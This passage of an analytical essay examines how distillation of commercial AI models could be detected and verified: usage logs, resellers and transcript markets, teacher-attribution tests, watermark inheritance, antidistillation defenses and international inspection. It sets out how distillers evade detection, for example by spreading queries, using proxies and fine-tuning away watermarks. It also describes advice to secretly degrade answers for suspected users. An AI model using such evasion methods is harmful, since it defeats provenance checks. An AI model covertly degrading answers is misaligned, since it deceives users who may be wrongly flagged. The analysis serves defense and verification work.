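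The most serious loss is the comparison in the last row, because a match would be strong evidence of a transfer. Billing records can show that a developer bought 6.4 billion tokens, but an investigator who later gained access to the developer's files couldn't use those records to tell whether the files contained those tokens.

### Models sold through another company's cloud

Anthropic also sells Claude through Google's and Amazon's clouds, where the ban on competing models still applies. A copy of Anthropic's terms for Amazon's service contains almost the same clause as its API contract. However, Anthropic may not have the same records of this use. On Google's cloud, Google's own monitoring systems check that customers comply with Anthropic's terms.

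The compulsory sharing rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggests that Anthropic doesn't automatically receive the text of exchanges with its other models. Amazon stated in its 2025 documentation that the companies whose models it hosted could not see customers' prompts or the models' answers. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic has attributed to Chinese developers mainly targeted its Opus models, which the sharing rule doesn't mention. If part of such a campaign ran through another company's cloud, Anthropic might have no text from that part to examine.

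The cloud company may not have a record of the prompts either. Under Google's *Abuse monitoring* in 2025, prompt logging for Google's own models applied only to customers who were on its standard cloud terms and did not pay by invoice. Those customers could ask for an exemption. Large companies commonly pay by invoice, so the rule probably left out many of the customers with the most traffic.

The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese developers spread their requests over several providers, clouds and aggregators. An aggregator offers many companies' models through one account, and the agencies say some automatically obscure information about the user. When requests are spread this way, each company sees only part of a campaign, which makes the traffic harder to count. It is also harder to detect, since Khilar's detectors stopped working when a campaign's accounts were a small share of the total.

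### Proxy resellers and the grey market

A reseller's account gives the provider a full record of the exchanges but little information about who was using it. Anthropic's September report describes one account that relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The reseller may know who its customers are, but it has no reason to tell an American company and may be outside the reach of American courts.

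Only some of those customers are distillers. Uren, drawing on Zilan Qian's profile of the market for the newsletter ChinaTalk, mentions professors, students, programmers, hobbyists and smaller resellers.

Heavy traffic through resellers is weak evidence of distillation, because other uses can produce it too. Anthropic found that a Chinese studio behind more than 20 dating apps had used Claude to play invented people in conversations with users. It also found that most of the studio's accounts came from proxy networks. The studio generated about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. By comparison, Xiaomi's alleged distillation campaign averaged about 20,000 requests a day.

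The total size of the market is unknown. Uren gives prices but doesn't estimate customers, traffic or revenue, and Anthropic's disclosures cover only what it has detected and chosen to report. Those disclosures do imply a minimum, since the campaigns Anthropic attributes to Alibaba and Moonshot totalled more than 170 million exchanges in three months, and it says that such developers generally reach Claude through proxy services. Ordinary users' traffic would add to that.

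Uren reports that Chinese users can pay 70% to 90% less than the official price, which suggests a well-supplied market. At those discounts, the 6.4 billion tokens in the worked example would cost $6,400 to $19,200 instead of $64,000. Resellers can charge so little partly because they exploit free credits and share subscriptions among customers. Some also sell records of their customers' conversations.

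Others charge for a leading model but secretly pass the query to a cheaper one. The developer of a student model could therefore believe it had trained on Claude's answers when many came from an open model. Even the developer's honest testimony about the teacher model would then be wrong.

### The trade in transcripts

A developer can distil a model without querying it if resellers sell their records of users' conversations. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors. People had held these conversations through apps or routing services, which recorded the text and sold it.

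Anthropic's logs could have contained every one of those exchanges without showing anything unusual, because real people wrote the queries for their own purposes and there was no campaign to detect. The sale happened later, between two other companies. Anthropic's contract would also be of little use against the buyer, which may never have accepted it.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it discovered the purchase. Most likely, SenseTime's engineers revealed the source of the data in the code or instructions they gave Claude while building their distillation pipeline. If so, Anthropic learned of the transfer because SenseTime happened to use Claude as a programming assistant, and it might never have found out if the engineers had used another assistant.

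A developer can also run the reselling business itself. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created it to collect exchanges for training.

The choice of models is weak support for that conclusion. Chinese customers can buy Chinese models directly, so any reseller might specialise in the American ones they can't. It is more suspicious that MiniMax hid its ownership, though a company might also want to hide a business that breaks two suppliers' terms. Anthropic doesn't say how it connected the shell company with MiniMax, or whether it has seen any of the collected text in a training set. The arrangement would still work well for distillation, because paying customers would supply varied, realistic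 queries and cover the cost of the answers.

### Answers that are already public

Researchers have published many of the datasets they made from closed models. Taori and colleagues released the 52,000 examples behind Alpaca and warned that OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models. Muennighoff and colleagues released their questions along with Gemini's reasoning traces and answers. WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Khilar used to imitate normal traffic, could also serve as training data.

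The provider's log might once have identified the people who collected the answers in each of these datasets, but it can't show who downloads the file afterwards. The website hosting the file may record downloads, but thousands of people download popular datasets for research, and copies circulate elsewhere.

Model outputs collected from the open web are even harder to trace. DeepSeek says its crawler picked up OpenAI's answers along with other web content, and DeepSeek may not have known which pages contained them.

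A student developer who relies on these sources can't choose the questions, and the answers may come from a model that is a year or two old. To get the newest model's skill at a particular task, the developer would still have to query that model or buy recent transcripts. But the thousand examples that sharply raised s1's mathematics scores are now free.

### Teachers on the student developer's own machines

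When a developer runs an open-weight teacher on its own chips, nobody else has a log of the exchanges. The developer usually breaks no terms either, because licences such as DeepSeek's permit distillation. If it rents the model from a hosting company instead, that company may have a log, but the teacher's creator doesn't.

Open models may be the largest gap in any scheme that relies on providers' records, because they are good enough teachers for many purposes. Guha and colleagues used the open model QwQ-32B as the teacher for all 1.2 million examples in their best training set. A developer that wants a narrow skill can often use an open model instead of a closed one, but not if it needs the abilities of the strongest closed models.

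Running the teacher in-house makes the computation more visible, because the student developer has to generate the answers itself. At the rate DeepSeek achieved when it created its own fine-tuning data, generating the 6.4 billion tokens in the worked example would take about 7,400 GPU-hours. Generation and fine-tuning together would occupy 64 chips for about six days, instead of one or one and a half.

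That amount of compute is still far below any reporting threshold. A cloud company could see a customer using 64 of its chips for a week, as many customers do, but couldn't tell from the level of use alone whether the customer was distilling a model or running a chatbot. Yet apart from the finished student model, that compute use may be the only sign of the transfer that anyone but the developer could observe.

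## Tests on the finished student model

A usage log can show that a teacher's answers left the provider's servers, but establishing that a student learned from them requires testing the finished student. Testing also avoids the problem of attribution, because the developer has put its name on the student. It can also work when no provider has a useful record, for example when a developer has bought transcripts from a reseller.

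### What a model calls itself and how it writes

DeepSeek's V3 often introduces itself as ChatGPT. This is the best-known evidence of its kind and the weakest, because a model can learn to do this from web text as well as from fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers. Suppose 60% of models fine-tuned on those answers call themselves ChatGPT, as do 40% of models trained on them only through web text. An investigator who started with even odds of distillation would raise the probability to only 60% after seeing a model call itself ChatGPT. A model that gives its correct name does little to rule out distillation, since any developer can teach a model its name.

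A student model's style is harder to change than the name it gives itself. In the 2023 experiments by Gudibande and colleagues, LLaMA learned to answer with lists, as ChatGPT does. But many models share such stylistic traits, so an investigator needs a way to distinguish between possible teachers.

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on text from each of five open models, then tried to identify each student's teacher from its output. Measuring how closely the student's text resembled each teacher's barely beat guessing, with an average AUC of about 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Checking which teacher assigned the highest probability to the student's text also failed. Gemma, one of the five teachers, gave especially low probabilities to summaries written by its own student.

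### Tests that name a teacher

Grammatical patterns gave better results. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced words with their parts of speech, so that "a gripping tale of" became determiner, adjective, noun, preposition. They trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher by the 50 most common four-word patterns in the teachers' text. The classifier then correctly identified the teacher from the students' text 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier that used the words themselves did slightly worse on most tasks and slightly better on general instructions.

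Those rates are too low to support an accusation. The classifier also has to pick one of the five teachers, even if the student learned from a sixth model or from none.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspected student with an earlier version of itself. For each candidate teacher $k$, they collect answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to a set of public questions and calculate

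$$f_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ell_R(y_i) - \ell_S(y_i)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average negative log-probability per token that a model assigns to a text, so it is lower for text the model predicts well. $S$ is the suspected student and $R$ is the earlier version. The score is high if the student predicts that teacher's answers much better than the earlier version does. The subtraction matters because some teachers write plain text that every model predicts easily.

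The researchers distilled 19 small students from three teachers, and the test identified the right teacher from four candidates every time. Without the earlier version for comparison, the same measure never identified two of the three teachers. With ten candidates, the test also identified R1 as the teacher of all six of DeepSeek's distilled models and of s1.1, a later version of s1 that had learned from R1. In one experiment, the signal appeared after only 32 training examples.

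However, the test needs the probabilities that both versions of the student assign to text they did not generate, which usually means downloading their weights. It also relies on the teacher's reasoning traces. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, accuracy on R1's students fell from 100% to zero. Outsiders would therefore struggle to test for a closed teacher whose provider hides its reasoning. The provider has the full traces and could run a better test if the student trained on those traces or something close to them.

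It is harder to establish that the student's teacher is among the candidates at all. To test this, the researchers required the top candidate to lead the second by a set margin. A margin chosen on their own students gave the right result in 85.5% of cases with those students but only 53.6% of cases with real-world models, where guessing would have been right half the time. The margin worked much better when they set it using other students of the same teacher. The test then detected six of R1's seven students and never picked another candidate as the teacher when they removed R1 from the list. When the calibration included no students of the true teacher, the test wrongly picked another candidate in 5 of 19 cases. A provider could avoid much of this problem by distilling a few students from its own model and using them to set the margin.

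Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, also tested DeepSeek-R1 itself. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. R1 also showed a signal that the researchers associate with o1's frequent use of unusual characters. They present these results as preliminary, and the results deserve little weight for three reasons. First, R1 scored 0.94 on the character measure, while four students deliberately trained on o1's answers scored between 0.06 and 0.07, so something other than exposure to o1 probably contributed to R1's score. Second, the earlier version used for comparison was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a far smaller and older model, so the score reflects everything DeepSeek changed between the two, including newer web data. Third, o1 hides its reasoning, and the test failed in the condition where R1 did the same.

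The same method suggests that Alibaba's QwQ-32B learned from R1. If so, Alibaba broke no rule, since DeepSeek's licence allows distillation.

### Watermarks that a student can inherit

A watermark is a pattern that the provider plants in the teacher's word choices. Models normally choose at random among likely next words. In one of the simplest watermarks, a secret key and the last few words together determine a number $r_v$ between 0 and 1 for every possible next word $v$. If the model gives that word a probability of $p_v$, the program picks the word with the largest value of

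$$r_v^{1/p_v}$$

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". In the example, the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%, and the key produces 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.9 for "grey". Each number is raised to the power of one over the word's probability, and the word with the larger result is chosen. Since $0.5^{1/0.6} \approx 0.32$ and $0.9^{1/0.4} \approx 0.77$, the model writes "grey". The key produces different numbers after different words, so over many sentences each word appears about as often as it would without the watermark. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can recalculate the numbers and see that the chosen words tend to have high ones.

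To test a text of $L$ words for this watermark, the holder of the key calculates

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{L} -\ln(1-r_i), \qquad z = \frac{S-L}{\sqrt{L}}$$

In text written without the key, each term averages 1, so $S$ is close to $L$. If $S$ is 10,400 for 10,000 words, $z$ is 4, and a score at least that high would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tries.

A student that trains on watermarked text can pick up the pattern without its developer knowing. If the teacher keeps writing "grey" after the same few words, the student learns to do the same. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that this leaves a detectable mark in the student, which they called "radioactivity". Their test checks whether the student's own text has an excess of the words that the watermark's key favours. It works only where the same preceding words recur, which happens constantly if the watermark uses one preceding word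 and much less often if it uses three.

Chang and colleagues designed *Watermark Basins* to avoid this dependence on repeated phrases. Their test works as follows:

1. The verifier asks the suspected student 1,900 questions and saves the answers.
2. It has the teacher answer other questions under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that the provider has never used.
3. For each set of answers, it calculates the direction in which training on them would move the parameters of a small, unrelated model.
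4. It removes the directions that text from ordinary models has in common, so that what remains reflects the key more than the subject.
5. It ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the student's.

The result is a p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key}}{1{,}000}$$

If the student never trained on text written with the real key, that key has no advantage over the decoys and should rank first only once in a thousand tests. The verifier needs only text from the student, but it must be able to run the teacher under any key it chooses, so it must be the provider or have the provider's cooperation. Preparing the 1,000 keys took about 450 GPU-hours, and testing each further suspect takes about 1.6 GPU-hours.

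The main experiment used 24 base models with up to 8.2 billion parameters. For each watermark setting, Chang and colleagues distilled 1,200 students on mathematics and tested them at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

| Preceding words the watermark uses | Students detected by *Watermark Basins* | Students detected by the 2024 test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1% |

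Many of the students that the new test missed had also failed to learn the mathematics. The test produced no false alarms on 50 students trained on the same teacher's unwatermarked text.

However, the stated false positive rate is an average over keys, and a provider may rely on just one. At a nominal rate of 5%, the median key falsely flagged 4.3% of samples from clean models, but the worst flagged 23% to 26%. Chance explains some of that spread, since there were only 129 samples. A provider should still test its own key on many clean models before accusing anyone.

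Some changes to the student after distillation weaken the mark much more than others. Compression hardly reduced detection if the student remained usable. After reinforcement learning, the test still detected every student at a 5% false positive rate and, with three preceding words, about half of them at 0.1%. Further supervised fine-tuning on unwatermarked text reduced detection much more. In the two versions that Chang and colleagues tried with three preceding words, detection at the 5% false positive rate fell to 6% and 21%. A commercial student would go through much more training after distillation, so a test that uses only its text could easily miss it.

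Fine-tuning did not remove the mark from the weights, though. A test that uses the student's probabilities found it in 98% to 100% of the same students. The test requires the student's weights and training text.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method from the same family. Anthropic introduced it in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act, not to catch distillers. Chang and colleagues tested a version of SynthID that uses the three preceding words, and detected 78% of 50 students at a 0.1% false positive rate. Anthropic says only that its version uses "a few words". The mark is sparser in code, where the model often has no choice of words. This is a serious weakness because many of the alleged campaigns targeted coding skills.

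According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark also covers Claude's text on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, so it would reach a student through some routes where Anthropic has no usable log, including resold transcripts. This kind of test can't confirm the campaigns that Anthropic dates in its September report, because they ran no later than July, before Anthropic introduced the watermark.

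### Changing answers to protect them

Providers can also change a teacher's answers to make them less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a method that estimates how much training on each possible next token would harm a student's performance on a chosen task. The method then makes the teacher more likely to produce the tokens that would harm the student, while keeping its output fairly close to what it would ordinarily have written.

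Antidistillation sampling also alters the text that honest customers receive. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested it at three strengths and found that it cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. They think even 10% would probably be too much for a commercial product. They also found that later training largely removes the harm to the student from antidistillation sampling at the two lower strengths, and from another defense, which shows customers only summaries of the teacher's reasoning.

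In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised American developers to subtly alter answers to suspicious requests to make them less valuable, MeriTalk reports. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) adds that the advice covers requests that providers believe with high confidence to be malicious, and that providers would not tell the user about the changes.

A mistaken flag can do more harm when the provider secretly alters its answers than when it closes the account. A customer who loses an account by mistake can appeal, but one who receives a subtly wrong calculation may use it in a bridge design or a medical report. Since most of a detector's flags can be false, a provider would need much better evidence than a single flag before altering answers. The accused companies may also notice the changes, since the NSA, CISA and FBI say these companies check the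 quality of the data they collect for signs of such countermeasures.

In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) adapt the sampling method to leave evidence in the student model instead of harming it. Their version favours the tokens that would make a hidden mark easiest to detect in the student. They report stronger detection than earlier fingerprints, with little loss of quality in mathematics, conversation or code.

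| Change to the teacher's output | Cost to honest customers | Evidence left in the student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark | No loss of quality in Anthropic's own tests | Yes |
| Antidistillation fingerprinting | A small loss of quality | Yes |
| Antidistillation sampling | Less accurate answers | None intended |
| Summarised reasoning | They can't check the full reasoning | None intended |
| Secretly altered answers | Worse answers for anyone wrongly suspected | Only if the changes are distinctive and the provider records them |

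Measures that only lower the value of what distillers take don't help an investigator, and summaries may even make the student model harder to test. A watermark is the better choice for a provider that wants proof of a transfer, because it affects customers so little.

### Text that was already on the web

The main difficulty for all these tests is that the web now contains a lot of AI-written text, so a developer can train on a rival's answers without setting out to collect them. DeepSeek says this happened with OpenAI's answers. An evaluator can't tell deliberate collection from accidental collection by a model's style or by what it calls itself, because the same text has much the same effect on the model wherever the developer found it.

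The method used by Rawat and colleagues can help if the investigator compares the student with the right earlier version. A base model has already been through pretraining, so comparing it with the fine-tuned model leaves out most of what both learned from the web. DeepSeek has published V3's base model, which would be a better reference for R1 than DeepSeek-MoE-16B. But a base model can also be the wrong reference. For students that had started from an instruction-tuned Llama, replacing that model with the base Llama as the reference cut accuracy from 100% to zero for one of two teachers.

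A watermark test is less likely to flag a model whose developer picked up marked text from the web by accident, because the test needs a high concentration of marked text. Chang and colleagues varied the share of watermarked examples in a fine-tuning set of 1,900. When the share was 10% or less, their test did no better than chance, and when it was 75% or more, the test detected over 90% of students at a 1% false positive rate. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer pretrained a model on billions of watermarked words from the web. The test's insensitivity to low concentrations would also make it harder to detect a distiller that mixed answers from several teachers, as the US agencies say the Chinese companies did.

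Neither method can rule out that the student learned from a published dataset. If a researcher collects and publishes a million of Claude's answers and another company fine-tunes a model on them, the model will carry the same mark as if the company had queried Claude itself. A provider could narrow down the source by using a separate watermark key for accounts it suspects. A student that carried that key's mark must have learned from text that those accounts received. However, Anthropic assures customers that neither its watermark nor its key reveals anything about users or organisations, and a key reserved for suspects would be hard to reconcile with that assurance.

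### Matching the log with the model

An investigator can use the provider's logs to decide what to test for. Anthropic says distillers write prompts to extract particular capabilities, so the subject of the queries suggests where the student should show signs of the teacher. Choosing the right subject matters a great deal when testing for watermarks. When Chang and colleagues tested students that had learned mathematics from a watermarked teacher, they detected 83% of them with questions from the same collection of problems, 4% with programming questions and 1% with ordinary chat. The false positive rate was 1%, so a verifier who tested the wrong subject would have detected almost none of the students.

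A tester can use the log's dates to choose two versions of the student to compare, one from before the campaign and one from after. The log also contains the instructions that the developer gave the teacher. These could help, because Rawat and colleagues identified the right teacher for only two of four students when the teacher had written in an unusual format that the testers didn't know. Anthropic says that every request in Alibaba's main campaign contained the same instruction, which a tester with access to the log could reuse.

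The answers themselves are the most valuable of all. The watermark test that still worked after further fine-tuning requires the text the student trained on, which outsiders seldom have. A provider that saved the exchanges has that text, and it can download the student if the developer has published the weights.

As a control, the provider could then have the teacher answer the same questions again and check whether the student assigns higher probability to the collected answers than to the new ones. General exposure to Claude's style on the web would raise the probability of both sets. Only training on the collected answers, or on copies of them, should raise their probability more than that of the new ones. This difference might be faint in a large model after much later training. The comparison is also impossible if the provider has deleted the text, as OpenAI's 30-day rule would ordinarily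 require.

Usage logs and watermark tests also reduce each other's errors. Testing 1,000 innocent models at a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about one false accusation on average, but a verifier can use logs to pick out one model beforehand. Suppose the logs suggest even odds that the developer trained on the provider's answers, and the watermark test detects 45% of models trained this way, with the same false positive rate. A positive result would raise the odds to 450 to 1. A negative result would lower the probability only from 50% to about 35%, and by less if the developer had since fine-tuned the model heavily.

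If the test is positive and the provider finds no matching traffic, the developer may have used transcripts, a published dataset or accounts that the provider never linked to the developer. The provider would know that the student had learned from its model, but would need the developer's records to find out how.

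## What it would take to use logs for verification

A provider can ban an account on its own judgement, but a government that accuses another of breaking an agreement needs evidence that other governments can check. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, asks whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its framework on the same two questions.

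To support a charge of distillation, a record must be correct, meaning that neither side could have forged it, and complete, meaning that it covers every route by which the developer might have obtained the answers. It must also arrive early enough for someone to act on it and identify an organisation for which the accused government is responsible. The accused must be able to check it without revealing its own secrets or learning the accuser's.

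### What the existing proposals would record

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a design that many later proposals draw on. Each AI chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory and stores a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the snapshot is altered. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask the developer for the transcript of the run that produced each snapshot. A registry of chip owners makes it hard for the developer to hide chips.

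To check a transcript, the two sides load it into a trusted cluster, a set of disconnected computers that both accept as secure, and rerun parts of the training there. Only the result leaves the cluster. Inspectors could also use the cluster to search the training data for forbidden content. A developer might construct a false transcript that leads to the same snapshot, and as of 2023 nobody had a provably secure way to detect this.

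Shavit calculates that 24,300 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching an owner of 100,000 chips doing a training run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The fine-tuning run in the worked example is less than a hundredth of that size, so inspectors would have to check most of the owner's chips every month to have the same chance of catching it. Shavit excludes small-scale training from the framework but acknowledges that fine-tuning a large existing model can do substantial harm.

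Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to check AI work, from security features inside chips to interviews and whistleblower programmes. They limit their analysis to thousands of chips running for months. They think states might want to verify restrictions on military models, among other rules, but note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes lower thresholds. The draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Developers would have to report all training code and data for any run above 10²² FLOP, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run on site.

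Those rules would cover the largest alleged campaigns. Training a student like DeepSeek-V3 twice on the 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax would take about 6 × 10²² to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so the developer would have to show inspectors the answers it had bought or break the agreement. But the run in the worked example would need no approval. It would take less than four days on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored.

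Lowering the thresholds again would also make it harder for inspectors to find the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and concludes that as thresholds drop, the search for hidden chips fails first. Satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but a smaller site is hard to tell from an ordinary building. The paper sorts the proposed policies into 34 categories, none of which covers records of API use.

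Proposals about inference, the running of a finished model, come closer to usage logs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves detecting forbidden uses to future work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that limiting connections between chips would not stop inference, which may come to make up most of the computation in training. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers signed proof of which model ran and signed records of a model's calls to other software. It rates both as supporting measures within one country but as main measures in an agreement between several countries.

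Baker and colleagues would have companies store prompts so that inspectors could rerun some of them and confirm how the chips had been used. These stored prompts resemble a usage log, but in this design, as in Shavit's, a company records its own activity, and inspectors mainly worry about what it has left out or disguised. A provider's log of a distillation records another company's activity, so the accused company also has to consider whether the provider has added anything.

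### Compute records and usage logs compared

| What the evidence needs | Compute records | Usage logs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | Good for large runs on registered chips, poor for small fine-tuning runs | Good for queries to one provider; no record of open models run privately or of later resale, and the provider may have deleted the text |
| Resistance to forgery | Inspectors can compare the records with chips, power use and staff interviews | The provider controls the whole record |
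| Timeliness | Inspectors can approve a large run before it starts | The log exists before the student model, but its meaning may become clear only later |
| Attribution | Chips have an owner and a location, though the owner may rent them out | Accounts may lead only to a reseller or a false identity |
| Checking without exposing secrets | Detailed designs exist, but they need much more testing | The log contains other customers' text and may reveal how the provider detects distillers |

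Records of chips are harder to forge than usage logs because chips take up physical space. A developer that claims to have 1,000 chips must have somewhere to put them, and an inspector can count them. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for compute rather than data partly because stored data takes up so little space. Usage logs are also easier to forge because the provider runs the teacher model, so it could generate any number of authentic answers and enter them under any account name.

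Verification requires attributing a violation to a government as well as a company. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations that they are well placed to notice. Suspicion then falls on the party named in a report, or on the company or government that failed to make one. This works less well for distillation, because the developer's government may see only encrypted traffic to a foreign server. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns they describe, but even if it was, that would not show that it ordered them.

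### A dispute between two states

Suppose states A and B have agreed not to build AI models specialised for weapons. A provider in state A finds 120 accounts that sent 40,000 queries in three weeks, nearly all about predicting the path of a moving object from noisy sensor readings. Every query asks for the reasoning in the same format. A reseller in a third country pays for the accounts, and the timing of the queries suggests that one program runs them. A few queries contain unfinished code with a project name that the provider connects to a laboratory in state B. State A accuses the laboratory of distilling the provider's model to guide missiles.

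If the answers average 8,000 tokens and the laboratory trained a 32-billion-parameter student on them twice, the training took about 70 hours on a single H100. Chip monitoring would have had almost no chance of detecting it, so the accusation depends on the log.

The provider can show an inspector the queries, answers, times, payments and network addresses, as long as it saved the text before its usual deletion date. The inspector can check that the accounts belong together and that the code contains the project name. But the provider will be reluctant to explain exactly how it linked the accounts, since other distillers could use the explanation to avoid detection. Shavit points out that the IAEA also keeps some of its detection methods secret. It can do so because it is an international body that acts for its member states. If a company withholds its methods, state B has to accept a competitor's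 conclusion.

State B could reply in several ways. The laboratory may say someone else used its project name. It may admit sending the queries but say it was evaluating the model, or working on air traffic control, which uses much of the same mathematics. It may say it bought the answers from a reseller and never used the accounts. State B can also argue that the laboratory has at most broken a provider's terms, because the agreement forbids weapons models but not distillation.

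Any of these replies could be true, and the inspector can't tell which from the log alone. The inspector would have to visit the laboratory and examine its training files, the student model and the model's test results. Finding 25,000 of the logged answers in those files would prove that the laboratory had the text. A training transcript of the kind Shavit describes could then show that the laboratory had trained the student on those answers.

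The central charge would still be unproved, because a model that predicts the paths of moving objects might guide a missile or warn airliners of a collision. To show that the laboratory had specialised it for weapons, the inspector would need to know what other data went into it, which tests it had to pass and who received it. State A would also need evidence that state B's government knew about the work or failed to prevent it.

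If state B refuses the inspection, tests from outside are unlikely to help. Outsiders may have nothing to test, since a weapons laboratory has little reason to publish such a model. Even if they had access, the result could be inconclusive. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) found that marks placed in a teacher model's answers did not consistently leave detectable evidence in the student models, and that the results varied with the extraction method.

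State A may also have something to hide, since its provider supplied the answers. If the agreement requires both states to stop their companies from assisting weapons projects, the provider has a reason to leave out of the logs any exchanges that its filters should have blocked. An inspector would have to look for omissions that protect state A as well as additions that incriminate state B.

For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then investigating the specific organisation. If that fails, the parties could use more intrusive checks, temporary pauses or partial penalties. The log in this case would justify the first two steps, but it would be poor grounds for a penalty.

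### A competitor as the record keeper

The provider stands to gain if its rival loses customers or access to chips. It also depends on its own government's goodwill. Uren notes that the US government kept its June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 in place until the end of the month. A company whose products can be restricted by its government has reason to cooperate when officials want evidence against a foreign competitor.

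American claims already face doubt in China. ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign' to Distill AI* quotes Xiao Qian, a Chinese scholar of international security, on a "hardening view in Washington" that ties China's rise in AI to market access and security concerns. Xiao writes that such beliefs are shaping US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

Defenders of the logs can reply that several providers have made similar findings. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which compete with one another, have all accused Chinese developers of distillation, and Mahmood adds xAI to the list. If competitors independently identify the same laboratory, their agreement is strong evidence. For example, if each of three providers names the wrong laboratory in 10% of cases and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong in at most one case in 1,000.

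If half of each provider's errors come from a shared source, such as a government tip or a list of suspicious network addresses, all three providers will be wrong together in about 5% of cases. That is 50 times as often as if their errors were unrelated.

Cooperation between providers makes such shared errors more likely. The NSA, CISA and FBI want model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators to compare what they see, which is good advice for detection. But once one company tells the others whom it suspects, their findings are no longer independent. Each company could preserve some independence by depositing a sealed finding with an outside body before they exchange information.

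Corroboration also protects against mistakes better than against a shared bias. The American providers have the same government and the same Chinese competitors, and would benefit from many of the same laws. State B would have more reason to believe a bank or cloud company in a neutral country. The reseller's own records would be even more convincing, because the reseller would be giving evidence against its customer and perhaps itself.

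### Government measures and identity checks

The US government's proposed measures would mainly help providers defend themselves. In an April 2026 White House memo, described by ASIS, Michael Kratsios promised to share information about foreign distillation attempts with AI companies, help them coordinate, and work with them to develop best practices. He also wrote that the administration would explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren was unimpressed, noting that this commits the government to exploring measures, not to taking them.

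Mahmood recommends that the government work with the industry to develop standards on distillation. Such standards could help with verification if they specified what a provider must record, how long it must keep the records and how it must count exchanges. Without a common counting rule, one company might include forwarded customer requests in its total and another might leave them out, so an inspector could not combine their figures.

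According to ASIS, a House committee report published a week before the memo recommended legislation to increase civil and criminal penalties for this conduct. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Penalties don't make logs more reliable, but a contested trial could test the logs, because the accused developer's lawyers could challenge the records and question the people who kept them. State B might still reject the verdict of a court in state A, and the developer might never appear for trial.

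Identity checks are a direct way to attribute API use to a customer. Providers and payment companies already use phone verification, card requirements and live biometric checks. Uren reports that intermediaries in the Chinese grey market defeat these checks with false documents or by recruiting real people to pass them in person. In the second case, the provider records the identity of a real person who isn't the account's actual user. An investigator who trusted that record would be worse off than one who knew only that the account was suspicious.

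The checks also affect many people who are not distilling anything. ASIS reports that the House committee found that the top listings for Claude access on the Chinese shopping site Taobao showed 50,000 transactions. Many of those buyers are presumably ordinary users. A provider could collect fewer identity documents by checking only large buyers and groups of linked accounts, but it would then miss small purchases, which may be enough for a narrow weapons project.

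### Records that neither side can quietly change

A provider can make its log tamper-evident, which means that outsiders can detect later changes. One common method links each entry to the one before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an exchange with its metadata, $H$ is a hash function and $h_i$ is the resulting fingerprint. If someone alters exchange 500, its fingerprint and all the later ones change. The provider could deposit the latest fingerprint every day with an outside body, and perhaps with state B. The deposit wouldn't reveal the text, but the provider couldn't later rewrite that day's log without being caught.

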